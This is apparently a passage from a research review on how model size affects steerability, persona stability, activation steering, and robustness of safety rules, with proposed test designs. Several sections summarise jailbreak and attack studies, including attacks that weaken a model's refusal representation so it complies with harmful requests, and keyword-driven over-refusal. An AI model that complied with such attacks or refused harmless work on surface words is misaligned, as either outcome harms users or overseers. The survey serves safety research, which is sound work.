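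The format of the replies may also distort such tests. In a follow-up with three models, Camassa and Shiller asked for a one-word classification of each question, which forced the models to read it. The pattern overrode the instruction about as easily as it did with fixed replies. When the instruction asked for random facts about a set topic, so that the replies varied but were unrelated to the question, the models resisted the pattern at least as well as in the translation and coding tests. Repeating the same word seems to encourage copying, so experiments with one-word answers may exaggerate how easily a pattern overrides an instruction in ordinary conversation.

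### Whether larger models keep a persona

Two of the tests with varied replies set a casual, emoji-filled persona against a formal academic one. Separate studies of persona stability, meaning how consistently a model keeps up a character or personality, have found conflicting effects of model size.

In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024), the smallest models kept the most consistent identity. Larger models invented details about themselves, which became part of the conversation and influenced their later responses. In *LLMs and Personalities*, by contrast, larger models answered personality questionnaires more consistently under most personas, although including the conversation history made answers more variable.

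A much larger test showed only a small benefit from size. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) collected over two million responses from 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. Even for models with more than 400 billion parameters, the responses had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale, and changing the order of the questions could shift the results considerably.

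These studies measure different things. A model could answer a shuffled questionnaire consistently and still describe an invented childhood as its own halfway through a long conversation. Stability also differs from selectivity, because a model that never left its persona would keep it even when a user asked it to drop it.

### Adding a vector instead of words

Activation steering, which Bigelow and colleagues combined with prompting, can also work without any change to the prompt. In the common method called contrastive activation addition, a researcher runs the model on pairs of examples that do and don't show some behaviour. The steering vector, v, is the average difference between the internal vectors for the two sets. At a chosen layer, the residual stream h then becomes:

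h′ = h + αv

Steering works only when its strength, α, is within a limited range, sometimes called the steering window. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested 150 concepts on three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. As α rose, steering succeeded more often at first, then less often because steering too strongly spoiled the output.

The 2026 post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that this window narrows as models get larger. For the post, Claude ran an experiment that asked Google's Gemma 3 models "What type of bird is a caracara?" The correct answer is a falcon. The steering vector was the difference between the model's internal vectors at "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. Claude increased the steering strength step by step and recorded how often the answer contained "owl". Five simple Python questions tested whether the model could still function.

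The smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still write code, but the larger ones became incoherent before they called the bird an owl. The larger models were therefore both harder to steer and quicker to break relative to the effect achieved, which is the reverse of the supposed trade-off. The author tried two more questions, about a capital city and a planet, on only the three smaller models. The gap between giving the wrong answer and becoming incoherent also narrowed with size on those questions.

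The test used only five coding questions, so one wrong answer changes the score by 20 percentage points. The author accepts that inserting a specific false fact may be unusually difficult and that the method may have been poor. The author also suggests that larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers. A commenter who used a different method to steer Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters saw no clear sign that size limited steering.

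Other studies also found resistance in larger models. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, tested one behaviour, refusal, at three sizes. They fitted this curve to the largest effect at each size, where x is the number of parameters in billions:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

It gives effects of about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion, so nearly all of the decline occurs between the two smaller models. A curve with three adjustable numbers can usually pass through three points, so the good fit is not evidence that the decline is exponential.

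McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that a model sometimes recovers while the steering continues. They asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and returned to the question. It restarted successfully in this way in 3.8 percent of its responses, while four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters did so in under 1 percent.

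The researchers can't tell whether size, architecture or training explains the gap, and they counted only restarts that the model stated explicitly. The recovery seems to depend partly on the model's own earlier text. When the researchers gave the unsteered 70B model an off-topic opening to continue, it corrected itself 7 to 13.5 percent of the time. Even activation steering therefore acts partly through context once the model has started writing.

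### When the same models seem to get easier or harder to steer

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found the opposite trend in five Pythia models. Between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the number of concepts that steering could affect rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, and the average increase in the target word's probability rose from 1.1 to 3.7 percentage points. Billa's explanation is that larger models' internal vectors for a concept point more directly towards the matching output words. Both this alignment and the number of steerable concepts levelled off after 2.8 billion parameters.

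Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers choose the steering strength and layer. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show how much these choices matter by steering Qwen3 models towards concepts such as Paris. When they added the raw vector with the same α at every size, the effect grew steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. This doesn't by itself show that steerability emerges with scale, because the raw vector's length ranged from 12 to 27 percent of the residual stream's, so the same α was a different intervention in each model.

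They corrected this by making the added vector a fixed fraction, c, of the residual stream's length:

h′ = h + c‖h‖u

Here u is the steering direction with length 1. They then counted a concept as steerable if its vector favoured the right words, a rival concept's vector did the reverse, and random vectors did neither. The table gives the percentage of concepts that passed at five model sizes, in order from 0.6B to 14B:

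| How the researchers chose the layer and strength | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same fixed choice for every model | 50 | 88 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| The best choice on some concepts, tested on others | 71 | 100 | 79 | 79 | 75 |

The fixed choice makes steerability seem to collapse in the larger models, but with the tuned choice there is no significant trend. The tuned effect, measured in log-probability, rose by 0.31 per doubling of size, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73, so a moderate benefit from size is still possible. Steering also had a significant effect in five larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, though Wu and colleagues tested those in less detail.

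The caracara experiment avoids one of these problems by testing many strengths, but its results may still depend on the layer. The steering method also matters. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that many models showed no improvement. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) covered 50 behaviours and found that success varied greatly with the type of behaviour, so results for inserting a false fact may not apply to changing a model's tone.

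The minimum useful size may also depend on the task. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) used steering to change which software tool a model chose. This worked on every instruction-tuned model with at least 4 billion parameters and unevenly on smaller ones. Above that size, a larger model wasn't always better.

Someone who can write the prompt may not need a steering vector. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares 23 methods on two models, and no activation method offered a better balance of effect and side effects than prompting. In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), combining a prompt with mild steering changed the topic and readability of summaries more in Llama models with 8 billion parameters than in those with 1 or 3 billion. The paper attributes this mainly to the larger model's better instruction following, so the benefit of size may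 have come through the prompt.

### Why one trade-off doesn't fit

The effect of model size on steerability depends on the kind of influence. As the Cerebras-GPT models grew, false claims influenced them less and random words influenced them more, even though the whole family was trained in the same way. A single trade-off between brittleness and steerability can't account for these results.

Part of the reason is that text gives a model clues about whether to accept it, such as whether it came from the user or a web page and whether it agrees with what the model knows. A larger model may use these clues better, which would make it both more steerable and more selective. A steering vector normally carries no sign of who added it or why. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues point out that a model therefore can't tell a helpful vector from a harmful one, so resistance to vectors would block both.

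An experiment on selectivity could give several sizes of one model family the same claim, once from a source with the authority to stipulate it and once from a source without that authority. In one prompt, the user would say that the capital of Germany is Munich in their novel, then ask for the capital in the novel. In the other, the claim would appear in a search result, and the user would ask for the capital of the real Germany. The experimenter would record how often each model answered "Munich", "Berlin" or something incoherent. If larger models answered "Munich" more often for the novel and less often for the search result, they would be more steerable and more selective.

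Such a comparison is fair only if it limits the side effects of steering vectors. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chooses the strength that changes behaviour most without lowering scores on three capability tests by more than a set amount, then checks that choice on new questions. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 37.5 percent of the chosen settings passed this check when the limit was 1 percentage point, compared with 72.7 percent at 3 points. Applying the same rule to several sizes of Gemma 3 would show whether the steering window narrows with model size.

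## What this implies for safety behaviour at different model sizes

Developers want some of a model's behaviour to stay the same however a user steers it. A safety rule, such as refusing to help with fraud, should apply based on what a request means. But training might teach a model to react only to the words that usually express that meaning, and those words can mean something else in a particular document.

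Suppose a pottery shop tells its assistant not to quote prices for "seconds", which it defines as slightly faulty plates. One customer writes that the checkout page froze for thirty seconds and asks what a perfect blue plate costs. Another asks the price of the plate with the chipped rim. A model that applies the rule to the word "seconds" will refuse the first customer and answer the second, while a model that applies it to faulty plates will do the reverse. Both models will refuse a customer who asks for the price of "seconds" in the shop's sense, so a test of only such requests can't distinguish them.

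### Rules tied to words and rules tied to concepts

Safety training seems to make models depend partly on wording. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes "lexical overfitting", a term from the XSTest benchmark of safe prompts, as sensitivity to certain words rather than to meaning. This sensitivity leads models to refuse harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that models refuse some harmless requests because they can learn to associate refusal with the harmless phrases that appear in harmful training requests. In the paper's measurements, the internal vectors of harmless requests that models refused were closer to the vectors of these phrases than those of harmless requests they accepted were. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

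*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) reviews experiments on open-weight models in which harmfulness and refusal had separate internal representations. Some attacks weakened the refusal representation without removing the harmfulness one, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Shifting the meanings of words can also weaken refusals.

One defence, *HARC* (2026), ties refusal more closely to the model's internal representation of harmfulness. It cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-70B from 61.8 to 6.4 percent, with almost no change in average general ability. Over-refusal rose from 4.8 to 6.5 percent on XSTest and from 2.0 to 7.4 percent on another test. We can only infer from these results that such a model would handle the pottery shop's definition better.

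### Two questions in one violation rate

A raw violation rate is the share of all test requests on which a model breaks the rule. It mixes two questions, whether the model understood the request and whether it then acted safely:

violation rate = P(understands) × P(violates, if it understands) + P(misunderstands) × P(violates, if it misunderstands)

In this invented example, a model that misunderstands a request never breaks the rule, so the second part is zero:

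| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the request | 20% | 95% |
| Violates the rule when it understands | 50% | 15% |
| Raw violation rate | 10% | 14.25% |

The large model is much safer than the small one when it understands a request, but its raw rate is higher. The small model's rate is low because it fails to understand many requests. If it learned to understand 95 percent of requests and became no more cautious, its raw rate would rise to 47.5 percent.

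Two real tests show signs of this, though neither isolates the effect of model size. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) compared two models that read text and images against versions of the same models enhanced for reasoning. The versions that understood the prompts better also gave more unsafe answers. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025), models that produced better plans, articles and code were also more likely to take harmful actions under attack.

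*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimates danger in a similar way, by multiplying a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its capability. The "safety gap" is how much this estimate rises when the model's safeguards are removed. This gap widened with model size in both families tested, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, so safeguards matter more in larger models. However, the capability score comes from harmless questions and may overstate how well a model could answer dangerous ones.

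Standard safety benchmarks can also give a model a higher score for failing to understand requests. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. The usual scoring gives 0 for a harmful answer, 1 for a safe one and 0.5 for one that is neither. A model that produced only gibberish could therefore score 0.5 and look safer than one that understood every request and refused 40 percent of them.

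On the HarmBench benchmark, the automated judge put 55 percent of answers from 16 of the models in the middle category, compared with 6 percent on a set of short, simple prompts. When Shaik and colleagues changed how they counted those answers, a model's HarmBench rank moved by an average of 7.4 places. Across all 26 models, parameter count had almost no correlation with the average safety score (0.10, p = 0.64).

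### Measuring comprehension separately

Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, ask a model a separate, harmless question about what an input contains, then calculate safety only for inputs it can describe:

conditional harmful rate = harmful answers to understood inputs / all understood inputs

They calculate a conditional refusal rate in the same way. For Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts text, images, video and sound, the conditional harmful rates were lower in the larger model:

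| Form of the request | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| One medium | 26.9% | 18.4% |
| Text with pictures, video or sound | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Text, sound and pictures or video together | 37.9% | 33.5% |

The larger model also refused more of the inputs it understood. But each model's refusal rate covers only the inputs that model understood, and those sets of inputs may differ in difficulty. Describing an input is easier, too, than recognising why a request about it would be harmful.

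Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, set a stricter standard. Their 2,902 harmful requests pair a spoken question with a short video from the user's point of view, as smart glasses might record it. A model counts as understanding a request only if it identifies both what the user wants to do and the harm that could follow. These are the results for the same two Qwen models:

| Outcome | 3B model | 7B model |
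|---|---|---|
| Understood and refused | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| Refused without understanding | 6.2% | 9.5% |
| Understood but answered | 24.0% | 33.0% |
| Answered without understanding | 62.6% | 43.6% |

The 7B model gave unsafe answers less often overall than the 3B model, 76.6 percent of the time compared with 86.6 percent. It was also slightly safer when counting only the requests each model understood, answering 70 percent of them compared with 77 percent for the 3B. Size therefore didn't produce the reversal seen in the invented example.

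In these results, a lack of understanding made models less safe. The 3B model identified the user's intended action more often than the 7B did (75.3 percent compared with 61.8) but recognised the resulting harm much less often (37.4 compared with 69.2). A model that understands a request but misses the harm may help readily, which is unlikely if it can't understand the request at all. Safety tests should therefore measure whether a model understands a request separately from whether it recognises that a rule covers it.

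Models also didn't always refuse when they understood a request. Together, the nine models in this part of the study refused 50.2 percent of the requests they understood and 24.4 percent of the rest. Gemini 3 Flash understood 70.7 percent of the requests and answered half of those.

### Robustness to attack across model sizes

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest controlled comparison. The researchers turned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. Within each task, the models had the same 20,000 training examples and faced attacks of the same strength. An attack counted as successful only if the model had classified that example correctly beforehand, so ordinary errors didn't count as a lack of robustness.

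Without safety training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, they succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 models appeared to resist attacks better on two of their four classification tasks.

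The trend was clearer in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, which had already had safety training. Their refusals became steadily harder to break as model size increased from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Without an attack, the smallest model refused only about 56 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 98 percent for the largest. The researchers then tested the attack on each model using only requests it had refused. The smallest model's refusals were still the easiest to break, although the test may have favoured it if it had refused mainly the most obviously harmful requests.

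Howe and colleagues also trained classifiers on attacked examples, which on several tasks reduced the attack's success rate from over 90 percent to under 20 percent within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same robustness. They also resisted a slightly changed attack better, but no size reliably resisted a very different one. If both sides doubled their computing power, the attacker gained the advantage at every model size, though less so against larger models.

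Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, tested something closer to remapping. They asked 21 models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters to label text as safe or unsafe after seeing examples, some with the wrong label. They measured the largest share of wrong labels at which a model stayed above 70 percent accuracy. With eight examples, this share was 0.44 for the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model, 0.51 for the 1.5B and 0.59 for the 3B. With four examples, the 3B did slightly better than the 7B (0.60 compared with 0.57). Base and instruction-tuned versions did about equally well once they could perform the task.

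The paper says that at most half of the labels were flipped, so it is unclear how some of these values can exceed 0.5. The measure also favours models that start with high accuracy, because they can lose more before falling to 70 percent. This may be why the result seems to contradict the Llama experiments of Shi and colleagues, in which larger models lost more accuracy when labels were flipped. Models that began below 70 percent had almost no robustness, largely because of how robustness is defined.

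*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a smaller comparison of seven models, found that attacks tended to succeed less often against larger models, but the correlation was not statistically significant (−0.64, p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62.0 percent of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, but 30.8 percent of the time against a Llama model with only 3 billion.

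In these studies, size alone doesn't reliably make a model robust, but size combined with safety training often helps. None of the studies redefines a word that a safety rule depends on. The idea that larger, safety-trained models would also do better in that case is an inference, and a doubtful one, because the effect of size on ordinary remapping varies so much with the task.

We can also infer, with better support, that small models make poor stand-ins for large ones in safety tests. A defence might seem to work on a small model because the model can't follow the test requests, then fail on a large model that can. A small model might also miss a harm that a larger one would recognise, making the defence look worse than it is. Researchers can still use small models to develop a method, but should repeat the final test at the size they care about.

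### Policies that define their own terms

Firms often need a model to follow an unusual definition. A medical site may allow nudity that a family site blocks, and two forums may define "toxic" differently. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can adapt to such differences, using 265 images and 28 policies. Models were asked whether an image broke the policy in the prompt. Nearly every image was acceptable under some of its prompts and not under others. A model earns credit on the policy shift score only when it correctly changes its decision for the same image.

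| Model | Accuracy | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 50.9% | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 52.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 56.5% | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 62.1% | 27.4 |
| 3B after training on changing policies | 73.8% | 64.8 |
| 7B after training on changing policies | 78.1% | 72.1 |

Larger models followed the policies better, but training helped much more. The training included pairs of prompts with the same image, where one policy allowed the image and the other blocked it. Size still mattered for new kinds of policy. The trained 3B model scored 79.0 on the kinds it had seen in training and 50.5 on new ones, while the trained 7B model scored 73.8 and 70.4.

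*SingGuard* (2026) gives a reason that ordinary safety filters do badly when the rules change. They train on content whose label never changes, so they can learn to predict the label from surface features and ignore the rules in the prompt. SingGuard instead trains on content that is relabelled when the rules are edited. On tests with changing rules, SingGuard was 74.2 percent accurate, compared with 64.7 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B.

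Very small models may struggle more with custom rules. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a filter with 8 billion parameters was 88.4 percent accurate on policies with 51 to 100 rules, while the version with 0.6 billion was less consistent. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) reports that larger models' decisions depended less, but still somewhat, on how the prompt presented a moderation policy.

Larger models aren't always easier to correct with a definition. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine models label toxic comments, then added the dataset's own definition, worked examples or both. These additions corrected only 34.8 percent of the original errors. The figure was 37.5 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 31.3 percent for the 70B version. But the 70B model made fewer errors to begin with, and those may have been harder to correct. With the definition, it was still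 more accurate than the 8B model (82.1 percent compared with 80.1).

Casanova and colleagues also gave the models definitions from the wrong dataset. The models labelled too few comments as toxic when the definition was narrow and too many when it was broad, but their average stated confidence stayed between 85 and 91 percent. A firm therefore can't rely on a model's stated confidence to detect a wrong definition in its policy.

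### What a good test would report

A test of safety under remapping doesn't need dangerous content. The pottery shop's rule would do, along with many others of the same kind. Experimenters would give the same prompts to several sizes of one model family, before and after safety training. Some requests would fall under the rule and others would only contain its familiar word. A control version would replace "seconds" with an invented word, to measure how much the usual meaning interferes. For each model, the report would give four results:

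- Comprehension: how often the model can say what a customer wants, and separately whether the rule covers it, when asked in a neutral question.
- Adoption of authorised definitions: how often it uses the shop's meaning of "seconds" where the shop's instructions apply. A matching figure for definitions from people with no authority to set them would show whether it is also selective.
- Safe behaviour given comprehension: how often it withholds the price of a faulty plate when it understands that the rule applies, and how often it still answers harmless questions about perfect plates or thirty-second delays.
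- Ordinary accuracy: how well it answers the same kinds of question with no special definition or rule.

Incoherent answers should have their own category rather than count as half safe. The report should also give raw violation rates, because violations affect users whether they result from misunderstanding or deliberate choice.

Comparing each model only on the requests it understands introduces a selection problem. If the small model understands only the easiest 20 percent, the large model's violation rate will include harder requests. Experimenters should therefore also compare the models on the requests that all of them understood, which requires a large test. With 200 requests, the small model in the invented example would understand 40, and its 50 percent violation rate would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The large model would understand 190, and its margin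 would be about 5 points.
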